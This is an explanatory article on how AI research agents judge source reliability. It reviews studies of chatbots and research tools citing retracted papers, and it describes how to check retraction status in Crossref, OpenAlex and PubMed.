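# Source reliability in AI research agents: retracted papers, predatory journals and search-optimised web pages

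## What reliability means and where a research agent judges it

A research agent is an AI system that plans searches, reads what it finds and writes a report with citations. It is built around a large language model, a program that learned to produce text from huge amounts of text and can use tools such as a search engine. Companies usually sell these agents under the name "deep research". OpenAI, Google, Perplexity and Elicit all offer one, according to *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a guide to AI tools for scientific work. A user types a question and some minutes later receives several pages of prose, with links for most of the statements.

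Reliability is how far a reader can trust a source's claims, given who made them, how they reached them and what has happened to the claims since. A paper can become less reliable years after publication even though its text stays the same. A link shows where a statement came from, but not whether the source is reliable. The scholarly literature includes retracted papers and papers that report experiments nobody did, and many web pages exist mainly to earn advertising money.

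### From a question to a cited report

Researchers divide an agent's work in slightly different ways. *Deep Research*, a survey by Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), distinguishes planning, question developing (turning each part of the plan into search queries), web exploration and report generation. *AI for Auto-Research* describes a loop in which the agent plans, retrieves, reads, updates its understanding and finally synthesises. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, by Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026), describes the work as three actions: search, fetch a page and stop. Whatever the agent fetches goes into a pool of evidence, and the model writes the report from the question and that pool.

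In an invented example, a physiotherapist asks an agent whether zinc tablets help broken wrists to heal. A 2019 trial with 240 patients, available online, reported that wrists healed nine days sooner with zinc. The journal retracted it in 2022 because the investigators could not produce the patients' records. Several decisions determine whether the trial reaches the physiotherapist.

A research agent starts by planning its search. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a system in which a lead agent splits the question into parts and hands them to subagents, which search in parallel. Each subagent needs an objective, an output format, clear boundaries and guidance on which tools and sources to use. That guidance already favours some sources over others. A subagent told to look in trial registers and medical journals will start there, while one given only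 the topic will take what the search engine offers. The subagent then writes queries containing words such as "zinc" and "fracture healing", and it has little reason to look for retractions unless its instructions mention them.

A search returns a ranked list, and a page below the cut-off isn't considered, however good it is. According to Google's *Automatically generating and ranking results*, its system works out what the user is looking for, then assesses which pages are relevant. The most basic signal of relevance is that a page contains the same keywords as the query. Among the relevant pages, the system then looks for signs of expertise, authority and trustworthiness, such as links from other prominent websites. Rank therefore depends on reputation as well as relevance, but a page has to be relevant first, and reputation can be slow to change. For example, news sites that linked to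 the zinc trial in 2019 probably still link to it.

Agents that search scholarly databases often rely on text matching, and there the point is starker. Orduña-Malea and Lopezosa (2025), in *Unraveling the Ai2 Asta Scholarly Research Assistant Citation System*, set out the steps of one such tool, Asta, from the Allen Institute for AI. Asta turns the user's question into two queries. One looks for keywords in about 108 million abstracts; the other looks for similar meaning in short passages from more than 12 million full papers. The tool then scores what comes back with a weighted sum, which has roughly this form:

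score(q, p) = a × similarity(q, p) + b × BM25(q, p)

Here q is the query, p is a passage, and a and b are weights. Similarity compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Texts on the same subject get similar lists. BM25 is a formula that scores a passage higher if it contains the query's words, especially rare ones. A second model reorders the results, and Asta keeps the 50 most relevant passages out of up to 256 passages and 20 abstracts. Asta then extracts quotations from them, sorts these by theme and writes claims with citations.

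Both terms in the sum depend only on the wording of the query and the passage. A retraction doesn't change the wording of the zinc trial's results section, so the passage scores as well in 2026 as it did in 2019. In the pipeline Orduña-Malea and Lopezosa describe, no step evaluates the study behind a passage.

After a web search, the agent chooses which pages to open using only each result's title, address and text snippet. These contain source cues, which are surface signs of credibility such as a university's name, a journal's web domain or the format of a scientific paper. The zinc trial looks credible at this stage because it has a journal's address and the word "randomised" in its snippet. Some agents rely on snippets without opening the pages, which Yu and colleagues list among their failure types as "surface-level skimming".

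An agent may fail to open a page for reasons unrelated to the page's quality. The link may be dead, the content may be a video, or the site may block automated visitors with a CAPTCHA. The agent then works with whatever it could open, which may be a free copy of the same paper or a blog post about it.

The subagent sends notes on what it has read to the lead agent, which decides whether to search further or start writing. When it writes, the lead agent has to decide which evidence to base the conclusion on. If the evidence also includes a later review that found no benefit from zinc, this is the best chance to catch the bad trial, because the conflict between them needs explaining. Yu and colleagues call the failure to examine such conflicts "contradiction neglect and sourcing bias": the agent relies on sources that it met early or that stood out, and does not cross-check. When the agent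 reads a false document also matters, since early reading can steer its next queries.

A research system may add citations only after it has written the report. In Anthropic's system, a separate citation agent receives the finished report and the documents and works out where each citation belongs. It can detect a claim that no document supports, but if the claim matches an unreliable document, it adds the citation as usual.

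### Relevance, citation accuracy and reliability

Suppose that the finished report contains the sentence "A randomised trial of 240 patients found that zinc shortened healing by nine days" and links to the 2019 paper, which its journal has retracted. The report is wrong to offer this trial as evidence, even though the link works, the paper is relevant to the physiotherapist's question, and the sentence accurately states the paper's finding. A careful reader who compares the sentence with the paper will find that they agree, and may become more confident in the claim.

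Relevance is how closely a source's content matches the question. Citation accuracy is whether the source contains what the report attributes to it. Both are easier to check than reliability, because a checker needs only the question, the report and the source. A checker would have to look outside all three to learn that the zinc trial is worthless as evidence.

That difference shows up in how developers grade agents. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026), a framework for evaluating citations, scores separately whether a link opens, whether the page is on the topic and whether the citation is factually accurate, since a working link to a relevant page may still not support the sentence that cites it. Anthropic's grading scheme includes factual accuracy (whether claims match the sources), citation accuracy (whether the cited sources match the claims) and source quality (whether the agent preferred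 primary sources to weaker secondary ones). A primary source is the document that first reported a finding, figure or decision. The zinc report would pass these three criteria, and it would pass the last because the retracted paper is the primary source.

Yu and colleagues propose to judge a report by how well it is grounded in the evidence pool, how consistent it is across the sources in that pool and how completely it answers the question. These criteria are sensible, but each compares the report with material the agent already has. If the sources in the pool are unreliable, a report can be faithful to them and still mislead the reader. Checking consistency helps only if the pool also contains a sound source that contradicts the unreliable ones.

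Reliability also differs from looking trustworthy and from being true. *DeepStress* (2026), a method for stress-testing search agents, independently varies whether a document looks trustworthy from its style, structure and address, whether it is relevant, and whether its claims are true. Anyone can imitate the cues that make a source look trustworthy. Readers ultimately want the truth, but an agent usually cannot observe it directly, so it judges reliability instead, meaning how far the available evidence justifies trusting a source. That judgement does not settle whether a particular claim is true. Zinc may still help broken wrists, for example, because the retraction removes one reason to think it does but does not prove that it doesn't.

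### Kinds of unreliable source

A retraction is a journal's formal notice that readers should no longer rely on a paper it published. Journals retract papers when serious flaws, whether from honest mistakes or fraud, come to light after publication. The paper normally stays online. *Communication of Retractions, Removals, and Expressions of Concern (CREC)* (2024), a recommended practice from the US National Information Standards Organization (NISO), says publishers should put "RETRACTED:" before the title, watermark the PDF and publish a separate notice, with links between the notice and the paper. Publishers delete the text only in rare cases, such as a court order or a threat to someone's privacy. An agent can therefore find and read a full retracted paper, and whether it sees a warning depends on how well the publisher and every site with a copy have marked it. Publishers are not required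 to follow the practice, and they do not always know where copies are. NISO also cautions that a publisher may lack the consent it needs to tag a paper with a finding of misconduct, and that people and machines may take the missing tag to mean that no such concern exists.

The reason for a retraction matters. Science Editor's *Committee on Publication Ethics Updates Retraction Guidelines* summarises the retraction criteria that the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journal editors, revised in 2025. They cover fabricated data and unreliable findings, but also duplicate publication and copyright infringement, which have little bearing on whether a result is true. They also cover reviews whose conclusions depend on retracted or corrected work, so problems in one paper can affect later papers that rely on it.

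An expression of concern is a weaker notice, in which a journal warns that a paper's reliability is in doubt. Journals issue these notices because investigations are slow and readers need a warning in the meantime. COPE recommends one when the concerns are substantial and credible but the editor lacks the information to decide on a correction or retraction, according to Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more*. The journal may later clear the paper, correct it or retract it. Some concerns are never resolved, and the notice stays in place.

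A predatory journal charges authors to publish while giving little or none of the peer review it advertises. Such journals exist because many universities count publications when they award degrees and promotions, so some researchers will pay for easy acceptance. Grudniewicz, Moher and Cobey (2019), in *Predatory journals*, report the formal definition that 43 participants from ten countries agreed on: entities that "prioritize self-interest at the expense of scholarship", recognisable by false information, departures from good editorial practice, lack of transparency or aggressive solicitation. The group left the quality of peer review out of the definition because outsiders currently have no way to assess it. A journal's predatory conduct is a reason to doubt a paper it published, because perhaps nobody checked the work, but the study may still be sound.

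A paper mill is a business that produces fake or low-quality papers and sells authorship of them. According to COPE (2024), mills create fake or manipulated data as well as articles. They profit from the same pressure to publish, which *Journal of Global Health's Guidelines for Reporting Analyses of Big Data Repositories* links to careers that advance on the number of papers. Mills have probably produced papers at scale by swapping technical terms in templates, according to *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research*. They are distinct from predatory journals, which sell publication, and their papers also get into respectable journals. An agent that trusts a journal's name will therefore trust any mill papers published there.

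On the open web, the usual problem is search engine optimisation (SEO) content, meaning pages written mainly to rank high in search engines. In its documentation for site owners, Google defines SEO as making a site better for search engines. This is not wrong in itself, and a hospital that wants patients to find its advice will do it. Google (2022) objects to content whose primary purpose is to attract search traffic, which exists because visitors from search engines bring sales and advertising income. A content farm is a site that publishes such content in bulk and as cheaply as possible, since each page view earns a little from advertisers. Anthropic's testers saw early versions of its agent prefer content farms to better sources that ranked lower.

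### What a subagent's summary leaves out

A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so a system that reads dozens of pages has to condense them. Anthropic calls its subagents "intelligent filters" because each one reads a large amount of text and passes on what matters for its task.

But the details that matter for the task are mostly content. A subagent told to find trials of zinc will keep the number of patients and the nine days, but it may well drop the journal's name, the banner at the top of the page and the authors' employer. A watermark might not reach the subagent at all if the software that converts the PDF to text skips it. The lead agent then receives a sentence such as "a 2019 randomised trial found faster healing with zinc", worded as neutrally as if the trial were sound. Another subagent may have read a content farm's article about the same trial and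 sent back "research shows zinc speeds bone repair", which looks to the lead agent like a second, independent confirmation.

If a sound page and a retracted page lead to the same note, no later model that sees only the note can tell them apart, however capable it is. A better lead agent helps only if it goes back to the page or if the note includes more than the finding.

In its post, Anthropic recommends that subagents save some kinds of output in files and pass along a reference, to avoid a "game of telephone". A builder could apply the same idea to sources by requiring every note to include the page's address, publisher, date, document type and any editorial notice. The citation agent in Anthropic's design receives the documents themselves, so it may see a retraction banner that was missing from the notes, but only after the lead agent has written its conclusions. Its job is to place links,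 so the zinc trial stays in the report unless the citation agent is also instructed to flag the banner.

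## How often AI research tools cite retracted papers

*AI models are using material from retracted scientific papers* (MIT Technology Review, 2025) tested four AI research tools in June 2025 with questions drawn from 21 retracted papers. One tool cited five of the papers and another cited 18, and no tool mentioned a retraction. Results in other tests range from one paper in 93 to about four in five. The spread is partly due to real differences between products and partly due to what the testers asked and how they scored the answers.

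An AI research tool can repeat a retracted finding from memory, because the model learned it in training, or through retrieval, where the tool searches for the paper, fetches it and writes from it. If a model repeats the zinc trial's result from memory, it either never learned of the retraction or does not connect it with the trial. If an agent fetches the trial and cites it without a warning, the database may have lacked the retraction notice, or the notice may have been lost before the model wrote its answer. It matters which kind of failure a test has measured, because a builder can fix a database but can't easily remove a finding from a trained model.

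### What models remember about retractions

Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues (2025), in *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?*, tested a model that had only its training to draw on, with no web search. In September 2024 they sent the titles and abstracts of 217 articles to GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, through an API. They chose articles with heavy news and social media coverage to maximise the chance that the model had learned about the problems. Journals had retracted most of the articles, and the others had corrections, expressions of concern or unresolved criticism online.

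The model graded each article 30 times on the UK's four-star scale for assessing university research. None of the resulting 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction, a correction or an ethical problem. Almost three-quarters of the articles got an average grade between three stars ("internationally excellent") and four ("world leading"). Timing doesn't explain these results, because the model's training data ran to October 2023 and the first serious concerns came later for only eight of the articles.

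The prompt never asked about retractions, so it is harder to tell whether the model lacked the information or had it and didn't use it. Khedkar, in *ChatGPT Fails to Flag Retracted and Problematic Articles*, quotes Mike Thelwall's reason for leaving the question out: "that's not what a user would do." For two further articles, the team mistakenly submitted the retraction notice as the abstract, and the model gave those articles averages of 1.01 and 1.13 stars. So it could mark a paper down for a retraction when the notice was in the prompt.

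Thelwall and colleagues then took 61 claims from the retracted articles, excluding papers retracted only for duplication or ethical violations, and asked the model ten times whether each claim was true. About two-thirds of the answers called the claim true, partly true or consistent with research. Only 1% called it false. Some of the positive answers may be right, since a retraction doesn't make a claim false. But the model endorsed a claim about the earliest cheetah species that depends on a forged fossil, even though the paper was retracted in 2012. The model expressed doubt more often about well-known health controversies. Five claims got a doubtful answer every time, three of them about COVID-19.

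In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) later took the 161 articles from the same set that journals had retracted before October 2023 and asked three models whether each had been retracted. The models worked offline, and all three were open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. OpenAI's GPT OSS 120B recognised 29 of the retractions (18%), Google's Gemma 3 27B recognised 25 (16%) and DeepSeek R1 70B recognised 19 (12%).

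All three models recognised the same 14 articles. Independent guessing would have produced less than one such match, so the models had retained some information about certain retractions from training. But when a model gave a detailed reason for a retraction, the reason was usually wrong, and the journal's name was often wrong too.

Thelwall also asked the models whether about 34,000 sound papers had been retracted. Given titles and abstracts, the models wrongly identified a paper as retracted only 28 times in almost 49,000 answers. Thelwall doubts that these false alarms reflect faults in the papers, because the same models reported "clear errors" in most papers they read. A "yes" is therefore a good reason to look up a paper's status, but users can infer almost nothing from a "no", because the models gave that answer for nearly every sound paper and for more than four-fifths of the retracted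 ones.

The wording of the prompt may have lowered the recognition rates. The models were told to answer "from its title and abstract", and they justified many of their negative answers by saying that the text contained no sign of a retraction. Some models may have only searched the abstract for a warning, without drawing on what they had learned.

False alarms were much more common in a test by Konradin Metze and colleagues, described in Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study*. They gave 21 chatbots a list of 132 references: 50 retracted papers by Joachim Boldt, 50 of his papers that haven't been retracted, and 32 papers by other people called J. Boldt. Joachim Boldt tops Retraction Watch's ranking of researchers by number of retractions. On average, the chatbots identified fewer than half of the retracted papers. They also wrongly flagged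 almost 18% of his unretracted papers, compared with about 4.5% of the papers by other authors. This gap suggests that the chatbots' answers were based partly on the author's reputation, which is a sensible reason for suspicion but doesn't show which of his papers to discard.

The chatbots' answers were also inconsistent. When Metze's team retested seven of the chatbots three months later, some answers now included hedges, such as that a paper was "worth double-checking". Chatbots such as Copilot can search the web, so this result probably reflects both training data and web search.

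Training data may be one reason models remember retractions poorly. In *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, Gracia (2026) looked for retracted papers in peS2o, a public collection of scientific papers for training language models. Searching by title and year, Gracia found about 12,200 of 38,422 retracted papers. For 79% of a checked sample, nothing in the collection mentioned the retraction. A model trained on the collection could learn those papers' findings without the retraction notices. Gracia does not trace any model's answers to this data, so the link remains a plausible guess. Missing notices also can't fully explain Thelwall's results, because those articles were famous and news coverage of their retractions was easy to find.

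### Questions that lead to a retracted paper

Most people ask chatbots about a subject, not whether a particular paper has been retracted, and retracted papers come up in the answers. Gu, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm*, studied this by asking ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, questions based on 21 retracted papers on medical imaging. According to MIT Technology Review, the answers referenced retracted papers in five cases and advised caution in three.

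ChatGPT cited sound papers in the remaining 16 answers, but Gu's team notes that it may have done so without recognising that other papers were retracted. *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* (Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues, 2026) cites Gu's study for unflagged use of retracted papers in more than 70% of prompts, which is hard to reconcile with five cases in 21.

A larger study from an overlapping team shows why counting citations of retracted papers can mislead. In *AI misuse of retracted literature*, Yao, Gu and colleagues (2025) turned the conclusion of each of 93 retracted stem cell papers into a question of the form "Which study concludes that...?" and put the questions to GPT-4o, DeepSeek-v3 and xAI's Grok 3. A correct answer names the paper and adds that the journal has retracted it, so citing the paper is a failure only if the warning is missing.

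ChatGPT based 74 of its 93 answers on retracted papers. It pointed out the retraction in 46 of them, according to the paper's table (the text gives 47), and gave no warning in the other 28, or 38% of the 74. Grok 3 used retracted papers in 69 answers and pointed out the retraction in 32, so more than half had no warning. The paper's text gives Grok 3's total as 53 at one point, but its table and later passages give 69.

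DeepSeek cited a retracted paper only once, the fewest of any model, and did not flag the retraction. However, it invented references in 82 of its 93 answers. The team also asked about 20 sound papers from the same journals and years. No model labelled any of them as retracted, but DeepSeek invented publication details for all 20.

The two studies used the same OpenAI model but found very different rates of use, five in 21 and 74 in 93. The form of the question is a likely cause, since "Which study concludes..." prompts the model to find one particular paper. Web search may be another, but Yao and colleagues do not separate answers based on a search from those based on memory. DeepSeek's invented titles suggest that it answered from memory, while ChatGPT seems to have searched, since it gave working links for some of the sound papers.

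### Tools that search the literature

MIT Technology Review reused the 21 retracted papers from Gu's study to compare the results with those of products that companies advertise for research. In June 2025, Elicit referenced five of the papers, Perplexity 11, Ai2 ScholarQA 17 and Consensus 18. All 21 papers had already been retracted when the reporters asked, and these tools search for sources, so a training-data cutoff does not explain the references.

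The companies' statements about their data fit the ranking. Elicit told the reporters that it removes papers marked as retracted in OpenAlex, a free catalogue of research, and that it was still adding sources. The Allen Institute for AI said its tool, Ai2 ScholarQA, does not automatically detect or remove retracted papers. The tool is now part of Asta, which scores passages only by their wording. Perplexity said it does not claim to be 100% accurate.

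Soon afterwards, Consensus began combining retraction data from publishers, data aggregators, its own web crawling and Retraction Watch's database. "Until recently, we didn't have great retraction data in our search engine," its cofounder Christian Salem told the magazine. In an August 2025 test with the same papers, Consensus cited five of them, down from 18.

This comparison is the closest the literature has to an experiment on a live product. The papers were the same, and the main known change was the data. Consensus may have changed other things over the summer, so the comparison wasn't controlled, and 21 papers from one field make a small sample. But the fall from 86% to 24% is large, and it didn't require a better language model. The five remaining papers show that adding data did not solve the problem completely.

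To examine more closely how tools succeed or fail, Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, published two tests in June 2025, each with a single retracted paper. The first used a famous case, a 2020 *Nature Communications* article about mentorship and the careers of junior scientists. *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works? (II)* describes the second, which used a 2020 paper whose retraction had attracted one post on Retraction Watch and one brief comment on PubPeer, a site where researchers criticise published papers. (Retrieval-augmented generation means having a model write from documents that a search has fetched.) In the basic test, Tay turned the paper's title into a question.

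Elicit, Ai2 ScholarQA and the deep research modes of general chatbots flagged the famous paper's retraction and gave some of the background. Scopus AI left the paper out of its results. SciSpace, Undermind, scite assistant and Primo Research Assistant summarised the study without mentioning the retraction.

Ai2 ScholarQA failed with the obscure paper. Tay thinks the tool had relied on other articles that discussed the famous retraction, and no journal article had mentioned this one. If that is right, the tool will miss most retractions, because authors who cite a retracted paper rarely mention the retraction. Gracia's study includes a check of 24 citations that appeared at least a year after the cited paper was retracted, and none mentioned the retraction. This would also explain why the tool impressed Tay but cited 17 of the 21 imaging papers without a warning.

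Undermind, by contrast, missed the famous retraction and caught the obscure one. Tay compared the reference lists and found that Undermind's records had "RETRACTED" in the title of the obscure paper but not the famous one. OpenAI's and Gemini's deep research modes caught both retractions. They search the open web, so they found the Retraction Watch post about the obscure paper.

In the second test, Tay could hardly get Elicit, SciSpace and scite assistant to return the paper at all, so they were barely tested. He speculates that some tools rank retracted papers lower, and that the famous one had enough citations to appear anyway.

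An AI research tool can omit a retraction warning from its answer even when its database contains one. Tay found that scite's ordinary search page marked a paper as retracted, while scite's assistant summarised it without mentioning the retraction. Librarians at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer centre in New York, found a similar problem in Elicit when they searched for a breast cancer paper that its journal had retracted in May 2025. According to MSK Library's *Retractions, AI, and the Risks of Biomedical Misinformation*, Elicit's summary gave no warning, although the full text it displayed was marked "RETRACTED" throughout.

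AI tools can also miss retraction notices in uploaded files. Tay gave several systems a PDF with "RETRACTED" stamped across the page and asked for a summary. OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Google's NotebookLM all summarised the paper without a warning. Tay blames the software that converts the PDF to text, but he also notes that systems tend to miss the stamp "unless you explicitly ask if the paper is retracted". If a model can report the retraction when asked, the stamp must have reached it, and the model left it out of the summary.

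Gracia's work on European Union law supports that reading. Five models had to choose whether the original or the corrected wording of a legal passage applies. Without labels, they picked the corrected version 53% of the time, which is close to chance. When each passage had a date and a label that marked the correction, the four larger models picked it in 99 to 100% of cases. The label was plainly relevant because the task was to decide which text to trust, but it isn't plainly relevant to a request for a summary unless someone has told the model that it matters. That is one more reason to require editorial notices in a subagent's notes.

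### Nine free tools and a strict scoring rule

In the broadest comparison, Labenbacher and colleagues tested the free versions of six general chatbots (ChatGPT 4 and 5, Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.5, Microsoft Copilot and Perplexity) and three products built for science (SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus) between June and September 2025. They used the ten most cited retracted articles and five of the most recent.

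For each paper, the researchers asked for an overview of its topic, relevant articles on that topic, and a summary of the paper. They also asked whether the paper had been retracted and why. They asked each question twice. They marked an answer wrong if it called a paper "controversial" or "heavily criticized" without stating that it was retracted.

Their main measure was the number of articles for which a tool got all five answers right. They also counted the retracted articles that appeared without a warning in answers to the overview and relevant-articles questions.

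| Tool | All five answers right (of 15 articles) | Retracted article in overview without warning (of 15) |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 | 8 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 | 7 | 6 |
| ChatGPT 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 6 | 3 |
| Perplexity | 5 | 6 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 4 | 2 |
| Consensus | 0 | 6 |
| ScienceOS | 0 | 6 |
| SciSpace | 0 | 8 |

The main measure requires all five answers to be right. That rule creates much of the contrast between the science products, which look useless, and the general chatbots, which look mediocre. If a tool answers each question correctly with probability p, and the answers are independent, it gets all five right with probability p⁵. For p = 0.9 this is 0.59, or about nine articles out of 15. For p = 0.8 it is 0.33, or about five. For p = 0.6 it is 0.08, or about one, so a tool that is right six times in ten scores almost the same as one that is always wrong. The formula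 is only a rough guide because real answers are not independent, since a tool that recognises a retraction will often be able to explain it.

The rule can also give a tool a score of zero because of one consistent weakness. Two of the five questions are about the retraction itself. A product that answers only from the text of scientific papers usually can't provide the reason a journal retracted one, so it will score zero even if it never recommends a retracted paper.

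The overview column is closer to what a research agent does, because users normally ask about a topic rather than a named paper. The science products still do worse here, but by a smaller margin. Together, they included retracted articles without a warning in 20 of 45 cases (44%), compared with 23 of 90 (26%) for the general chatbots. Claude came second on the main measure, but its overviews included as many unflagged retracted articles as Consensus's did.

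Even the overview figures are hard to interpret, because a tool passes whenever it leaves out the retracted article, whether it filtered the article out or never found it. Labenbacher and colleagues say they cannot tell which happened. In a later check, the tools found comparable sound articles in up to 90% of cases, but by then the products had newer versions. ChatGPT 4 had also written the search keywords, which may have helped ChatGPT.

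Raters judged that Consensus changed its answer on 19 of 75 repeated questions, and ChatGPT 4 on two. A count from a single run, including MIT Technology Review's, could therefore shift by a few papers if someone repeated it. That variation is unlikely to account for a fall from 18 to five.

### Why the science-specific tools did worse

Labenbacher and colleagues suggest that AI tools built on scientific papers handle retractions worse than general chatbots because of their narrower design. Several of these tools use their own fixed databases, which they do not regularly update from PubMed, the main index of medical research, or from Crossmark, a service through which publishers announce changes to papers. ChatGPT 5 and Claude search more widely and get more frequent updates. The team calls this a possible explanation and says its data can't establish the cause.

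Smaller tests gave similar results. When librarians at Memorial Sloan Kettering opened the retracted breast cancer paper in SciSpace, they got what seemed to be the original PDF, with no retraction watermark. They asked SciSpace's chat function whether the journal had retracted the paper, and it replied, "Sorry, this is not discussed in the paper." The chat function had only the paper's text, and a copy made before the retraction wouldn't mention it. Tay told MIT Technology Review that most academic search engines don't check retraction data in real time.

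General chatbots have an advantage in spotting retracted papers, which comes more from searching the web than from better judgement. A search for a paper's title can turn up the retraction banner on the publisher's page, or a news story or blog post about the retraction. A closed database of papers contains none of these unless someone adds them. The advantage is smaller when the retraction got little publicity, and it disappears when the chatbot answers from memory.

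Elicit is an exception among the specialised science tools. On the 21 imaging papers, it did better than Perplexity, which searches the open web. At the time, Elicit was also removing papers that a catalogue had marked as retracted. Together with the change at Consensus, this suggests that specialised tools do badly because they lack retraction data, not because they are specialised. A buyer would learn more by asking a supplier where it gets its retraction data and how often it updates it than by asking which language model it uses. However, no database lists every retraction.

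### Newer models

All of these counts, including those in Thelwall's 2026 paper, come from models released by August 2025. GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-v3, Grok 3, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 2.5 belong to earlier generations than the models in use in late 2026, and the newest models tested were GPT-5 and GPT OSS 120B. No comparable count for the current generation seems to have appeared. The old rates are therefore not reliable estimates for today's products, especially agents that open more pages and check more claims than their predecessors did.

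McIntosh and Agrawal (2026), in *When Truth Pays the Disinformation Tax*, offer some evidence that the problem persists. In a 2026 exchange, they asked ChatGPT for trustworthy studies of how soy labels affect taste. It picked out one paper, which it called "the most directly relevant" and presented as peer-reviewed. The paper was by Brian Wansink, a former Cornell food researcher whose work was discredited after critics found duplicated text and problems in the data, and the journal had retracted it in April 2017. When they asked for a trustworthy article on TIGIT, a molecule that regulates immune responses, ChatGPT recommended a 2015 paper that its journal had retracted in July 2024 for falsified data.

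McIntosh and Agrawal do not name the version of ChatGPT or say whether it searched the web, and two chosen examples can't show how often it cites retracted papers. But their questions asked for trustworthy research, which should be more likely than most requests to prompt a check for retractions. The soy retraction was also more than nine years old, so it came well before the training cutoff of any current model.

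## How to check whether a paper has been retracted

A research agent can check whether a paper has been retracted with a few database queries, without relying on its language model's training. It finds the paper's identifier, looks it up in up to three databases, reads any retraction notice and records the reason and date. It repeats the lookup just before delivering the report. The data is free for ordinary use, and the search engine Consensus cited far fewer retracted papers after adding data of this kind.

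### Finding the paper's DOI

A DOI (digital object identifier) is a permanent code for a publication. An agent that fetched a paper from the journal's website usually has the DOI already. If it doesn't, it can search for the title in Crossref, the organisation through which most publishers register their DOIs, and compare the authors and year of each result with the paper's.

Titles can be hard to match across databases because some databases add "retracted" to the start of a title or "retracted article" to the end. Sebo and Sebo (2025) had to match titles by hand for this reason in *Comparing the performance of Retraction Watch Database, PubMed, and Web of Science*. An agent should remove those words and ignore capitalisation and punctuation when it compares titles.

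A retraction check should also tolerate small differences in other details. *Assessing database accuracy for article retractions* (2025), by the same two researchers, checked Retraction Watch's records for 35 retracted papers and found errors in 16 of them. The errors included seven wrong publication years and six mistakes in authors' names, but none in the year of retraction or the reason for it.

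Builders can use an existing package for the matching instead of writing their own code. *Detect Retracted References in Documents and Bibliographies* (Sofi-Mahmudi, 2026) describes a free package for the programming language R that looks for exact identifiers first, then similar titles. It gives each match a quality score, so an agent can treat a title-only match as provisional until it has read the retraction notice.

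### Looking it up in three databases

Crossref is the best place to start, because it combines the retractions that publishers report with data from Retraction Watch, whose staff look for the many that publishers don't report. Crossref acquired the Retraction Watch database in September 2023, and Retraction Watch still updates it every working day (Crossref documentation, *Retraction Watch*). The database also covers preprints, book chapters and conference papers (Typefi, *What is the Retraction Watch database?*). A new retraction may still take longer than a day to appear, since someone has to find the notice and check it by hand.

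To check a paper, the agent requests its record from Crossref and reads the "updated-by" field, which shows whether and when the journal retracted it. The retraction notice normally has a separate record, whose "update-to" field points to the paper. If a developer confuses the two fields, the agent will look for "update-to" in the paper's record, find nothing and treat a retracted paper as sound. Entries from Retraction Watch also have a record number that identifies a row in a downloadable file. That row contains the reason for the retraction and usually the DOI of the notice.

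OpenAlex, a catalogue of about 465 million works from the non-profit OurResearch, has a yes/no field called "is_retracted". OpenAlex's *Attributes* lists the Retraction Watch database as the field's source, so a "yes" doesn't independently confirm what Crossref shows, and a new retraction can't appear until OpenAlex has copied it. OpenAlex is still useful because it groups the versions of a work, so an agent that has only a preprint's DOI can use it to find the published article.

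Tesseract Academy's *Science has no Shepard's* (2026), a self-published comparison of four databases, found that OpenAlex's yes/no retraction field marks about 95% of retraction notices as retracted papers. An agent builder who removes every marked record also removes these notices, which explain why papers were retracted.

The other error was that, from December 2023 until March 2024, OpenAlex marked about 2,300 works as retracted when they had received only corrections or expressions of concern (Portenoy, 2024, *Retractions data update*). *(Non-)retracted academic papers in OpenAlex* (Hauschke and Nazarovets, 2025) traces the mistake to OpenAlex, which had reduced the several kinds of notice in Crossref's accurate data to a single yes-or-no field. OpenAlex fixed the error, but a tool built on an old copy of the data may still contain it.

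PubMed, the US National Library of Medicine's (NLM's) index of biomedical research, labels a retracted paper "Retracted Publication" and links to its retraction notice, according to NLM's *Errata, Retractions, and Other Linked Citations in PubMed*. NLM works from what journals publish, so for medical papers these labels are a partly independent check on Retraction Watch.

PubMed has sometimes been very late to record retractions. Decullier and colleagues (2014) tracked retraction notices from 2008 and found that the number in PubMed did not settle until November 2011, 35 months later. This figure is too old to estimate today's delay, but it is a reason for caution.

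A research agent needs to record failed lookups separately, so that nobody mistakes them for lookups that found no retraction. A lookup may fail because a server is down or because the agent has used up its free OpenAlex requests, which Tesseract Academy puts at roughly 1,000 a day. Sofi-Mahmudi's package lists the affected papers as unchecked, and its strict setting stops with an error.

### Reading the notice and repeating the check

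A database entry is enough reason for an agent to stop relying on a paper, but it often lacks the detail needed to decide what to do next. NLM does not separate honest errors from misconduct, OpenAlex's retraction field gives no reason, and Retraction Watch picks its reasons from a fixed list. The retraction notice may explain whether the problem affects one table or the whole dataset. Many publishers, including *Nature* and the *BMJ*, put their notices outside paywalls, according to MIT Technology Review.

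The agent should then save the paper's DOI, the notice's type, date, DOI and stated reason (quoted), and when and where it looked the paper up. This information also has to appear in the finished report. Tay recommends using ordinary code to mark retracted papers in the citations, because a language model may leave the warning out. He also suggests giving the model the notice so it can explain what happened.

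The agent repeats the lookup just before delivering the report, because the list of sources may have changed. A subagent may have added a paper late, or the system may have reused notes from an older project. The final check should therefore cover every paper in the finished reference list and use live data.

Users who keep a report for months can continue the checks themselves. According to Retraction Watch's *'A threat to the integrity of scientific publishing'* (2024), the reference managers Zotero and EndNote alert users when a journal retracts a paper they have saved, but no single method catches every retraction.

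### How complete the data is

In October 2026, Gracia randomly sampled 400 papers from the Retraction Watch database, all retracted at least two years earlier. OpenAlex contained 397 of them and flagged all but five (1.3%) as retracted. Tesseract Academy found a lower failure rate of 0.1%, with 22 unflagged papers among 20,779.

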